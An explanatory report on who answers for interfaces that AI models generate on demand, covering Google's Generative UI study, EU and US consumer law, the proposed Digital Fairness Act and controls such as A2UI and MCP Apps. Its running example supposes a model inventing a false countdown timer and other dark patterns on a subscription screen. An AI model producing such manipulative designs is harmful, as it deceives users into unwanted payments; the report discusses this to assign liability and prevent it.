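# Accountability when AI generates each user's interface on demand

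## What a generated interface is and what it changes for oversight

A generated interface is a screen, or part of a screen, whose layout, wording or controls an AI model produces at the moment of use. For example, a person types a request into an assistant, and a form, a comparison table or a checkout page appears that no designer has drawn and that perhaps nobody will see again. In most software, designers and engineers agree on a screen in advance, test it, release it, and show it to everyone who reaches the same point in the program. Regulators, courts and companies' own reviewers built their methods around these fixed screens. When the interface is generated, there is no fixed screen to review, so the operator, the company that puts the interface in front of users, needs other ways to answer for what people saw. The operator may have built the model or may be using another company's.

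### How a model makes a screen

Attempts to generate interfaces from a description go back to the 1990s, but the early systems needed structured input or a restricted language. In November 2025, the blog post *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) announced a Google system that works from ordinary requests. The paper *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design and testing in detail.

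The user's prompt can be a single word or a page of requirements. The model receives it together with long system instructions, which the operator writes and the user does not normally see. Leviathan and colleagues reproduce an example of about 3,000 words from an early prototype. The developers tell the model to build an interactive application even where a line of text would do, so a question about the time yields a working clock. They require it to run a web search for any claim about a named person, place or organisation, and to leave out controls that do nothing. They also tell it to interpret the request, plan the application, run the searches, list about a dozen possible features and discard the weak ones, in that order. The system fills in the date in the instructions and, if the user has shared it, the location.

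While generating the page, the model can use tools, mainly web search and image generation. Some results go back to the model, and others go straight to the user's browser to save time. The model outputs a complete web page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the standard languages for a page's content, appearance and interactive behaviour. Small programs called post-processors then repair common faults and report errors. The browser displays the resulting page as it stands, and no person looks at it before the user does.

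The rendered screen, which is what the device displays, depends on more than the finished code. Under the prototype's instructions, the model writes each image into the page as an address, and the browser then requests the picture from Google's server, which finds or generates it. Part of the styling comes from a code library that the browser downloads from another site. The layout adapts to a phone or a desktop, and scripts can change the content while the user watches. An operator that stored only the code would therefore have an incomplete record of the screen, and running the model again on the same prompt may well produce a different page.

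The operator still has considerable influence over what appears. When Google's researchers replaced the short passage on style in the system's instructions with longer ones that specified colours and fonts, the pages matched the new style, down to the icons and generated pictures. When they removed the passage on design philosophy and its examples, the score from human raters fell from 1553 to 1451 on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 of 100 comparisons. The operator can change every screen the system produces by editing a few paragraphs, although nobody at the company has approved any individual screen.

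### What Google's preference study measured

The same researchers tested whether people like the generated pages. They drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and dropped 8 that looked nonsensical or sensitive. For each of the remaining 92, they compared five formats: the generated page, a website that a human expert had made for that prompt, the top Google Search result, a chatbot answer in plain text, and a chatbot answer in markdown, the headings, bullets and tables that assistants normally use. Two raters judged each pair of formats and could prefer either one or stay neutral.

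Raters preferred the generated page to the markdown answer in 82.8% of judgements and the markdown answer in 13.9%. They preferred the human experts' page to the generated one in 50.0% of judgements, preferred the generated page in 35.3% and were neutral in the rest, so the researchers say their pages are at least comparable in half of cases. On a separate set of 100 information-seeking prompts that the team wrote itself, raters preferred the generated page to markdown in 90.5% of judgements, but favoured the experts' page over it by 55.5% to 30.0%. The experts were freelance web developers who were paid 100 to 130 dollars per site, spent three to five hours on each and could use AI tools. Their sites are a respectable standard for comparison, though a lower one than a checkout page that a company's design team has worked on for months.

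The comparison left out generation speed, because raters saw pages that the team had produced beforehand. This is a large omission, since the system often took a minute or two per page, and Leviathan and colleagues name slowness as a main limitation. Showing the page while the model was still writing it cut the wait by about half. How people would have chosen if they had to wait is an open question.

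The more serious limit for oversight is that the study measured how much raters liked the pages. Several of the information-seeking prompts asked for shopping comparisons of air fryers, electric scooters and phones, and a rater could easily prefer an attractive comparison that left out a cost. The researchers also counted output errors, such as broken code. On the LMArena prompts, these fell from 29% with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and its successors. A misleading page that raters liked and that ran without errors would count as a success on both measures.

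### Three degrees of freedom

Products differ in how much of the screen they leave to the model, and the differences matter for nearly every question of accountability.

In the narrowest arrangement, developers build complete elements, such as a map or a flight card, and the model decides when to show them and what data to put in them. Leviathan and colleagues call this "Templated UI" and trace it to Bard, Gemini's predecessor, which Google connected to its other apps in 2023. ChatGPT's flashcards look like a recent case. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them, the model supplies the questions, and each card flips when tapped and has buttons for marking the answer as known or unknown. Since September 2026, ChatGPT plugins, which connect outside services, can also show their own panels and forms in the conversation.

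With a component catalogue, the model assembles a screen from a fixed list of parts, such as buttons, tables, sliders and text fields. It chooses the parts, their order and usually their wording. The designers have tested each part, but they cannot have tested every arrangement. A catalogue of 20 parts allows 3.2 million ways to stack five parts in a column, not counting differences in wording.

ChatGPT's Intelligent UI is probably a generated interface. OpenAI introduced it with the GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026 for paying subscribers, and for free users starting the next day. It lets ChatGPT mix text with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as calculators and bill splitters, and choose the format without the user asking. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) reported from the press briefing that the visual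 elements come from a library of components on which OpenAI had pretrained the models. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lamb roast and got a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the number of guests changed.

The placement is uncertain for two reasons. A catalogue in the strict sense needs software that rejects any part outside the library, and Wheatley's account of the briefing establishes only that the model was trained on the library, which makes it tend to use those parts. OpenAI also lists games among the possible results, and a game needs its own rules as well as buttons, so the model may be writing some of the behaviour itself.

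When the model writes free code, it no longer chooses from a list. It writes the page from scratch and can produce any control, text or animation that a browser can display. In Google's dynamic view, launched as an experiment in the Gemini app in November 2025, Gemini designs and codes a new interactive response for each prompt. Google brought the same capability to AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, initially for paying subscribers in the United States. Leviathan and colleagues describe the tools and simulations there as built on the fly for the user's question. Google developers went further in a 2025 prototype, a simulated desktop in which a Gemini model wrote a new screen after every click.

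### A plan picker with a free trial

In the running example for the rest of this report, a user asks an assistant to compare streaming plans. The model generates a plan picker that shows the plans side by side, highlights one of them, and includes a button that starts a 7-day free trial. The trial renews at 14.99 a month unless the user cancels. The example is useful because the request is ordinary, yet the picker involves a price, consent, a deadline and a recommendation.

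It also has plenty of room for dark patterns, or deceptive designs, which deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Examples include a shop that adds an insurance policy to the basket and leaves the customer to notice and remove it, and a subscription service that lets people sign up with one click but makes them phone to cancel. In the plan picker, the button might read "Start free" in large type while the 14.99 price appears in pale grey at the bottom of the page. Somebody at the company would have chosen or at least allowed the grey on a fixed page, but a generated page can show it to one user and not the next without anyone having made a decision about it.

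Assistants can already complete purchases of this kind. According to OpenAI's Filipino-language release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), ChatGPT Wallet began rolling out to some subscribers in the United States on 13 November 2026. It lets an agent, a version of the assistant that carries out tasks by itself, pay after the user has reviewed the merchant, items, total and card and confirmed with a fingerprint or face scan. On the first day of a free trial the total is zero, so the user must learn of the 14.99 charge from the item description or the earlier plan picker, which the model may have written.

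### What a fixed screen made possible

If a streaming company had built the plan picker in the usual way, a designer, a lawyer and perhaps an accessibility tester on its staff would have reviewed it before release, and one of them might have asked for the renewal price in larger type. This review was worth the effort because users got the same page that the reviewers had approved.

Outsiders relied on the same stability when they inspected a page. An official at a consumer authority, a journalist or an academic could visit it, photograph it and reasonably assume that other customers saw much the same thing. If a customer later complained that the renewal price had never appeared, the company could show a court the version that was live on that date, which required little more than a dated archive of versions.

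The fourth benefit was control of required wording. Laws, regulators and safety policies require certain disclosures, such as a price, a risk warning or a notice that content comes from an AI. On a fixed screen, a lawyer settles the wording once and it stays where the designer put it. A model that composes the page may shorten or paraphrase the wording, move it below a button, or leave it out.

None of this was fully true even before generated interfaces. Companies have long run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and keep the one that performs better, for instance by producing more sign-ups. They also personalise pages, changing the offers, their order and sometimes the prices based on what they know about the visitor. An inspector could already photograph a page that most customers never saw, and a customer could complain about a version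 that the company had since withdrawn.

Those variants were finite, however. An employee had written each one, or the template and rules that produced it. The company could in principle list them all, give each a version number and record which customer received which. Reviewing 200 variants of a trial page was tedious but possible. A model writing free code produces screens that are on no list, in wording that no employee has read, and the first person to see a given screen is the customer it may mislead. The model also varies sentences that companies used to keep the same across their tests, including the one that gives the renewal price.

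How much of the older review practice still works depends on how much freedom the model has. If the plan picker is a finished widget, a reviewer can examine it as before and only needs to check that the data are right. If the model uses a component catalogue, the reviewer can approve the price label and the trial button but must still consider what happens when the model places them far apart. If the model writes free code, the reviewer can only read the system instructions and look at a sample of outputs, which may not include the page where the 14.99 price is grey.

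## Deciding who answers for a generated screen

Suppose the plan picker shows a timer above the trial button, counting down ten minutes until the offer ends, although the streaming company offers the trial all year. The operator never asked for a timer, and the user asked only for a comparison. The model added it, perhaps because so many sales pages in its training data have one. The user presses the button before the timer runs out, forgets about the trial, and a week later pays 14.99.

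### Four parties and one timer

The developer trained the model and so shaped its default behavior. The operator chose the model, wrote the system instructions and put the result on the user's screen. The merchant, here the streaming company, supplied the offer and receives the money. The user wrote the prompt. One company can fill more than one of these roles. For example, Google is both developer and operator when Gemini generates a page in Google's own app.

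The case for holding the operator responsible is that it could have kept the timer off the page by forbidding timers in its instructions, leaving them out of its component catalogue or checking the page before sending it. The model's developer could make invented timers rarer in every product that uses the model, but it does not know the terms of this trial, so it cannot tell a false deadline from a real one.

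The merchant's position depends on what it supplied. If its data feed described the trial as a "limited offer", the false claim started there. If the feed was accurate, the merchant may learn of the timer only when complaints arrive, although it keeps the 14.99. EU law on unfair commercial practices counts anyone acting on behalf of a trader as a trader. A commission for each trial would support the argument that the operator was selling for the merchant, and both companies might have to answer for the screen.

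The user's prompt shaped the screen, but the user asked only for a comparison and so is not responsible for the false deadline. That would change if the user had written "give me ten minutes to decide", because they would then have asked for the timer. It would also change for someone who coaxed the model into displaying a subscription at 1 a year, because contract law generally does not let people enforce an offer they knew to be a mistake.

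Contracts between the companies can settle which of them finally pays. They do not bind the user, who cannot tell whether a timer on the screen came from the model's training, the operator's instructions or the merchant's feed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later rulings

Air Canada once tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

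In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. By the same reasoning, accurate terms elsewhere on the streaming company's site would not excuse the timer.

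The decision binds no other court and leaves two difficulties unresolved. Air Canada both ran the chatbot and sold the ticket, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between an operator and a merchant. Negligence also depends on care, so an operator that had tested for invented timers and blocked most of them could argue that it had been careful enough. Much of consumer protection law does not offer that defence.

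Two weeks later, the Regional Court of Kiel in Germany reached a similar result. A company-information portal had wrongly reported that a firm faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets, and it blamed its automated processing. The court held the portal directly responsible because the portal had itself decided to publish through software.

Claims against developers have instead relied on product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app after a teenager's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. Product liability fits injuries better than unwanted subscriptions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software, but the harms it compensates are injury, damaged property and lost data.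 None of these cases concerned a page that a model had composed.

### The rules already in force

Few people will sue over 14.99, so much depends on the rules that public authorities can enforce.

In the EU, the law most likely to apply to the invented timer is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans false statements that an offer will last only a very short time, made "in order to elicit an immediate decision". An operator that denied having this purpose could still breach the directive's separate ban on misleading actions, which does not mention purpose. That ban covers false information that is likely to lead an average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

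The EU's Court of Justice applied that ban to a single mistake in a 2015 case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company. UPC gave one customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so the customer paid two providers for a few days. The court held that giving wrong information to one consumer could be a misleading practice, and that the company's lack of intent was irrelevant. An operator can therefore break the law with a generated screen that one person sees once. If the operator earns nothing from the trial and merely answered a question, its better defence may be that it was not promoting anything.

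Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A breach requires neither intent nor financial loss. However, the article binds only platforms that store users' content and spread it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces, and it exempts small companies. It probably does not cover an assistant's private reply to one person. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the General Data Protection Regulation already covers, so it does not apply to the timer even if the plan picker appears on a marketplace.

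Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act sets a much higher threshold. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It binds the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them, so it could apply to both the developer and the operator. The distortion may be the system's objective or only its effect, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. The harm requirement is harder to meet, because one unwanted charge of 14.99 is hardly significant. Harm to a group also counts, so an authority would have a better case if the same timer had affected many thousands of people.

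In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce and binds most businesses, with exceptions such as banks. Under the FTC's test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The invented timer meets both conditions, and the agency need not prove intent or actual loss. Unfairness is harder to establish because it requires substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury.

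It is less clear whether Section 5 applies to the developer. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. The agency set aside the resulting order in December 2025. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model seems even less likely to be liable, unless it also runs the product that shows the page.

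California's consumer privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect" of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the state's regulations, intent is one factor among others, and an interface may still be a dark pattern if the business did not intend the effect but knows of it and fails to correct it. This suits generated screens, since an operator will often discover a bad pattern only after the model has produced it. Because the definition covers privacy choices, it would apply to a timer that rushed the user into sharing their viewing history, but California would have to pursue the timer on the trial under its general laws on advertising and unfair competition.

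### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that deals with interfaces directly. It would repeal the 2005 directive, carry over its substance and replace 27 national versions with one directly applicable text. It is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Digital Fairness Act* that the regulation would cover any trader that targets EU consumers, wherever the trader is based.

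According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the general ban in Article 10(1) would forbid a trader to design, organise or operate an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in any other way likely to materially distort people's economic behaviour. The verbs come from Article 25 of the DSA, but the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface and would drop the exclusion for practices under existing consumer law. A breach would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not also have to show that the practice fails the general fairness test.

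A trader has only a weak argument that it did not "design" a timer its model invented. The argument would be that designing implies a decision and nobody made one. But the three verbs are alternatives, and a trader operates an interface whoever or whatever drew it. The trader also does some designing in the ordinary sense, because its instructions shape every page and could discourage timers. The test is the likely effect on consumers, which is the same whether a person or a model placed the timer.

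It is less clear whether the ban applies to each screen or to the system as a whole. If it applies to each screen, one false timer in a million pages is a breach, and no operator that lets a model write unrestricted code can be sure of complying. If it applies to the system, an authority would have to show that the operator's method of generating pages is likely to deceive, and the operator could cite a low error rate in its defence. The phrase "in a manner that is likely to deceive" allows either reading. The UPC ruling supports applying the ban to each screen, at least for the rules on misleading information that the proposal carries over.

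Article 10 applies more clearly to the operator than to the other companies, because neither a merchant whose plan appears in someone else's assistant nor a developer that only licenses the model operates the interface. The proposal divides responsibility more explicitly in influencer marketing, where brands must ensure, by contract or other means, that the influencers they use comply. A similar duty on merchants that pay for placement in an assistant would give them a reason to check how the assistant presents their offers.

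### Ten blacklisted patterns

The proposal adds a section to Annex I listing patterns that are unfair in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports ten patterns from a leaked draft, and MainWP's *Digital Fairness Act Could Reshape Online Business* paraphrases ten from the published proposal. The right-hand column shows how each might appear in the plan picker.

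| Pattern, as MainWP paraphrases it | Possible form in the plan picker |
| --- | --- |
| False claims about availability or popularity | "Only 5 trials left today" |
| Persistent messages during ordering that suggest scarcity | A timer that follows the user from the comparison to the payment page |
| Defaults the consumer must reject, or inferred consent to pay for extras | A sports package with its box already ticked |
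| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | A decline button reading "No, I prefer to be bored" |
| A false impression that the prominent option is the only one | A large premium plan, with the cheaper plan behind a small link |
| Repeated requests to reconsider a choice already made | The trial offer returning after every refusal |
| Misleading or ambiguous wording, such as double negatives | "Untick this if you do not want to skip the trial" |
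| Price, contract length or renewal terms less prominent than other key information | The 14.99 renewal price in pale grey |
| Notifications that falsely suggest contact or a need for attention | "Your account needs attention", when it does not |
| Disproportionately many steps to refuse, withdraw or change a choice | One tap to start the trial and six screens to stop it |

False scarcity is one of the Commission's standard examples of a dark pattern. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, illustrated dark patterns with an untrue claim that only five items were left. The invented timer still fits the new list imperfectly, because it misstates the offer's deadline rather than the stock, and a timer on a single screen may not be persistent. The older ban on false time limits would cover it,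 because the proposal carries over the existing blacklist.

A truthful timer is a harder case. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* noted that the Commission's earlier consultation covered pressure through urgency claims even where the offer was in fact limited in time. MainWP's version of the entry on persistent messages likewise does not require the claim to be false. An operator that checks every deadline against the merchant's data could therefore still have a problem if the model repeats the deadline at each step of the order.

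The Commission could add or modify blacklisted patterns through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted in the main law. This would help if models produced unlisted tricks. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and an outright ban might be one. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the power is too narrow, because the Commission could update the sections on digital practices but not the rest of the blacklist, which includes the old entry on false time limits.

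### Circumvention, fines and timing

Article 29 bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the proposal's digital fairness chapter, and Sibony and colleagues note that it expressly includes interface design. It might apply to an operator that removed pressure tactics from its own templates and then told the model to "maximise trial starts" in the parts it writes freely. Article 29 applies less clearly to the invented timer, since the operator gave no such instruction, and Article 10 already covers the timer.

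The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements with an EU dimension. In coordinated cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least 2 million euros where turnover data are missing. A timer that one person saw would not qualify as widespread, but similar timers that the same model produced for users across much of the EU could.

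The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes that as short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. An operator of generated interfaces can change its instructions in an afternoon, but it needs longer to confirm that the model follows them. Negotiations will probably take up most of the time before the rules apply. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the whole act would apply to companies by 2030 at the latest.

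### Objections from industry and consumer groups

A common complaint is that the act would repeat existing rules instead of streamlining enforcement, a concern that the law firm Goodwin (2025) reported among sceptics a year before the proposal. The timer partly supports them, because the 2005 directive already prohibits it. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, replies that the act fills gaps left by the DSA and the AI Act. The draft also gives way to other EU laws where they overlap. For false timers, the act would mainly improve enforcement, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. For the pale grey price, it would also give companies a much more specific rule than they have now.

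A&L Goodbody, another law firm, objected in *Digital Fairness Act* that the current consumer rules were "still bedding down", with cross-border investigations and class actions increasing each year. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, cites a study the Commission published in 2022 in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. The study found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. That figure shows how common dark patterns were, but it is too old to show whether more recent enforcement has worked.

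The Commission estimates that the measures would also cost businesses 678 million euros a year (Seyfferth, 2026, *Digitale Fairness*). Its impact assessment estimates that they could prevent 13.7 billion euros of consumer harm a year (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*), about 20 times the cost. Both figures come from the institution proposing the law, and the benefit includes the value of people's lost time, which is difficult to measure.

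BEUC's main argument for the act is that companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities through design, such as "low stock" warnings, so legislators must set clear red lines. A natural objection is that a list of banned practices dates quickly, especially when a model can produce a new variant for each user. The general ban in Article 10(1) is meant to catch what the list misses, but it leaves companies less certain about what they may do.

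Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the prohibitions but argues that the act still leaves too much of the work to users. Much of this criticism concerns addictive features such as endless scrolling, which adults would have to switch off themselves. Virkkunen answers that many adults like some of these features, such as the streaks in language-learning apps, and should have the choice. The criticism applies less to Article 10, which requires no action from users.

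Enforcement is a more serious concern. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, criticises much of the proposal as too soft but calls the ban on manipulative design ambitious, if authorities can enforce it effectively. An authority would first have to discover the invented timer, which only one customer saw.

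## Limiting what the model may generate

An operator can keep the invented timer off the screen far more easily than an authority can find it afterwards. To keep it off, the operator must decide before release how much of each screen the model may write, because the operator can vouch in advance only for the parts the model cannot change.

### Sorting screens by risk

One workable rule is to restrict the model more on screens where a mistake could do more harm. Where a mistake would do little harm, as in a quiz or a chart of last month's viewing, the model may write its own code. Where people will make a choice or fill in a form based on what they see, it should build the screen from a component catalogue. Screens for payment, consent, medical doses and deletion should be fixed, because users often cannot undo the results and reviewers know beforehand what each screen must contain. Designers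 should draw these screens, reviewers should approve them, and the model should at most decide when to open them.

In the plan picker, the comparison can come from a catalogue. The trial offer, including its price, renewal terms and two buttons, should be a locked component, meaning the model cannot change its wording, look or behaviour. The whole page on which the user confirms a card should be fixed.

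The operator should sort by action. This is safer than leaving the sorting to the model, which could mistake a purchase for a comparison. The operator lists every action that spends money, shares data or deletes something, and its server carries these out only on a request from the fixed screen, identified by a one-time code. A page in free code may still contain a "Start free" button, but pressing it only opens the fixed screen. *The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI may reorganise companies, proposes a similar design in which the system generates small widgets when it needs them and, before any irreversible action, shows a confirmation screen listing the affected systems and expected changes.

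Medical doses do not fit this scheme, because a wrong dose can do harm as soon as someone reads it, without any request to a server. The operator can build a fixed card that takes the dose from a drug database, but the model can still write a dose from memory in an ordinary sentence. The operator therefore also needs a program that recognises when text is about doses, and that program will miss some cases.

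### A2UI: the model sends a description

Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) presented A2UI, short for "Agent to UI", an open format for interfaces built from a catalogue of parts. The model sends a description of the screen in JSON, a text format for structured data, rather than executable code. The operator's application then draws the screen from its own parts. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) calls this approach "bounded generation".

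The A2UI specification (2025) sets out a loop of prompting, generating and validating. The operator's software puts the catalogue and examples of valid messages into the model's prompt, and the model writes a message. A validator checks the message against the catalogue's schema, which defines the allowed and required fields for each part. If the message is valid, the renderer (the software that draws the screen) displays it. Otherwise, the validator returns an error that identifies the faulty field, and the model can try again.

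A message for the plan picker might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "v1.0",
  "createSurface": {
    "surfaceId": "plan_picker",
    "catalogId": "streaming_catalogue_1",
    "components": [
      {"id": "root", "component": "Column", "children": ["title", "trial"]},
      {"id": "title", "component": "Text", "text": "Plans with live sport"},
      {"id": "trial", "component": "TrialOffer", "planId": "standard"}
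    ]
  }
}
```

The Column stacks a title above a trial offer. A2UI's *Catalogs* lists the 18 parts of the basic catalogue, which include Column and Text. The operator would add TrialOffer. The operator could set up its catalogue so that the validator treats changes to this message as follows.

| Change to the message | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A CountdownTimer component | Rejected, because the catalogue has no such part |
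| A colour field on the Text component | Rejected, because Text has no such field |
| A TrialOffer without a planId | Rejected, because the field is compulsory |
| A TrialOffer directly inside a Modal (a pop-up window) | Rejected, if the operator allows it only inside a Column |
| A Text component reading "Offer ends in ten minutes" | Accepted |

The rejection of the Modal depends on placement rules introduced in version 1.0, which is a release candidate. A2UI lists 0.9.1 as the production release. Version 1.0 also leaves colours and fonts to the application, which should rule out the pale grey price. However, a message may carry optional metadata, and the specification suggests styling changes as one use for it. A renderer must ignore metadata it does not recognise, so the operator can prevent these changes by not supporting them.

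The last row shows the main limit of the method. The validator checks the structure of the message, and a false deadline has the same structure as any other sentence. The same problem applies to default settings. The specification includes a sample contact form with the details of a fictional John Doe filled in and the box "Subscribe to our newsletter" already ticked. The tick may record a choice he made earlier, or it may be the kind of default that the Digital Fairness Act would blacklist. Either way, the message contains the value "true", and the validator accepts it.

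### MCP Apps: the page exists before the request

MCP Apps gives the model less freedom. It extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), the extension was available in Claude, ChatGPT and several programming tools by April 2026, and OpenAI had made it the standard way for other companies to build interactive features inside ChatGPT.

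*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) specifies that an outside company registers its page templates before anyone uses them. Suppose the streaming company offers a tool called "compare plans" and registers a template for the results. When the assistant connects, the operator can fetch the template, review it and store its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. When a user asks about plans, the model calls the tool with details such as "live sport" but writes none of the page's layout. The streaming company's server returns the matching plans. The assistant then opens the template in a sandbox, a sealed frame that cannot reach the rest of the application, and passes in the data.

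This changes who makes the design decisions. With A2UI the operator owns the parts, while with MCP Apps the merchant writes the page and the operator decides whether to admit it. If a timer appears in the template, someone at the streaming company put it there, and the operator had the chance to notice it. The specification calls for a review for "obvious malicious patterns", but a reviewer looking for malicious code could easily miss a price shown in grey. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that a sandboxed interface "can still display misleading content".

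A matching hash also does not guarantee that a template runs only reviewed code. By default a template cannot load anything from other sites, but it may declare sites from which it needs scripts, and the owners of those sites can change the scripts after the review. An operator that relies on hashes should reject templates with outside scripts, at least for screens that lead to a purchase.

### Rejecting a part or the whole screen

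Mantis' *Composer generative UI* documents strict limits for a data-exploration tool hosted at MIT's computer science laboratory. The tool's assistant can mix text with 12 kinds of part, such as headings, tables and cards, but the model cannot supply page code, styling or outside links. A single view may hold at most 32 parts and 16 kilobytes, which stops the model from hiding something in a huge screen. An application also has to show something when validation fails.

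If a view is too large, has an unknown version number or has a faulty outer structure, the software shows the user readable text instead. If only one part inside a valid stack or grid is faulty, the software replaces that part with a small warning that does nothing when clicked, and displays the rest.

Dropping only the invalid part of a screen suits a data tool, where the other tables stay correct. On the plan picker, this could remove the renewal notice but leave the trial button working. The operator should either put the price and the button into one component, so that they fail together, or discard the whole screen whenever a required part is invalid.

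Mantis also limits what a valid view can do. Actions such as running a task need a second click to confirm, stay disabled while the message is still arriving, and run at most once per message. Developers who add an action that changes stored data must have the application supply the description that the user confirms, so that a model that misdescribes the action on screen cannot affect the wording of the confirmation.

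### Locked components

The simplest locked component is a finished widget tied to a tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. The model calls the tool, and the server draws the weather card from the tool's output.

How firmly a component is locked depends on which fields the model fills in. The A2UI documentation includes a sample flight card with fields for the flight number and the fare. Only the flight number is required, so a card with a missing or wrong fare is still valid. The TrialOffer in the example message has only one field of its own, the plan's identifier. Its code looks up the plan in the merchant's data and adds the terms ("7 days free, then 14.99 a month until you cancel"), a button to start and an equally large button to decline. The model can still pick the wrong plan, but it cannot misstate the price of the plan it picks.

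Other parts in the catalogue can defeat the lock. In A2UI, an ordinary button can call any function the catalogue makes available to the screen. If "start trial" is one of them, the model can build its own offer from a Text and a Button and leave out the price. The operator should keep that function out of the catalogue and inside the TrialOffer's own code. It should also check every catalogue its application supports, because A2UI 1.0 lets the model mix parts from several catalogues on one screen.

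A2UI also lets a message attach a spoken label to any part of the interface for screen readers, the programs that read a screen aloud to blind users. The specification requires this label to override the visible text, so a button that shows "Submit" can be announced as "Send Form". A valid message could give the trial button the spoken label "Start free" while sighted users read the full terms. Another setting hides a part from screen readers. A locked component should ignore both settings, even though this departs from the specification's literal wording.

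### Checks on the rendered screen

Valid messages can still produce bad screens, so the operator also needs to inspect the result. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) explains that reading the code cannot establish whether an interface will display at all or which controls it will offer, so the software has to load and run it in a browser. The paper's system does this while training a model. To save time, it keeps one browser running and gives each interface an isolated session; no content leaked between sessions in a test of 1,000. An operator checking live screens would need the same isolation because the screens may contain personal data.

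For the plan picker, the operator could run these checks before it activates the trial button.

| Check | How the software measures it | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The renewal price is visible without scrolling | The browser reports the position of the price line, which must lie wholly within the first view on the user's device | On a phone, a tall picture pushes the price off the bottom edge |
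| Text contrast is at least 4.5 to 1 | The software compares the colours of the text and its background | The price is pale grey on white, at about 2.3 to 1 |
| The accept and decline buttons are of similar size | The smaller button must have at least 80% of the larger one's area | "Start free" fills the width of the screen above a small "No thanks" |
| Nothing covers the renewal notice | At several points inside the notice, the browser reports the topmost element, which must be the notice | A chat bubble sits over the renewal date |

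The contrast threshold comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. The contrast ratio is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 and L2 are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white has a ratio of 21. Pale grey text with a luminance of 0.40 on white has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.45, or about 2.3. WCAG accepts a ratio of 3 for large text, but an operator can require at least 4.5 for prices at any text size.

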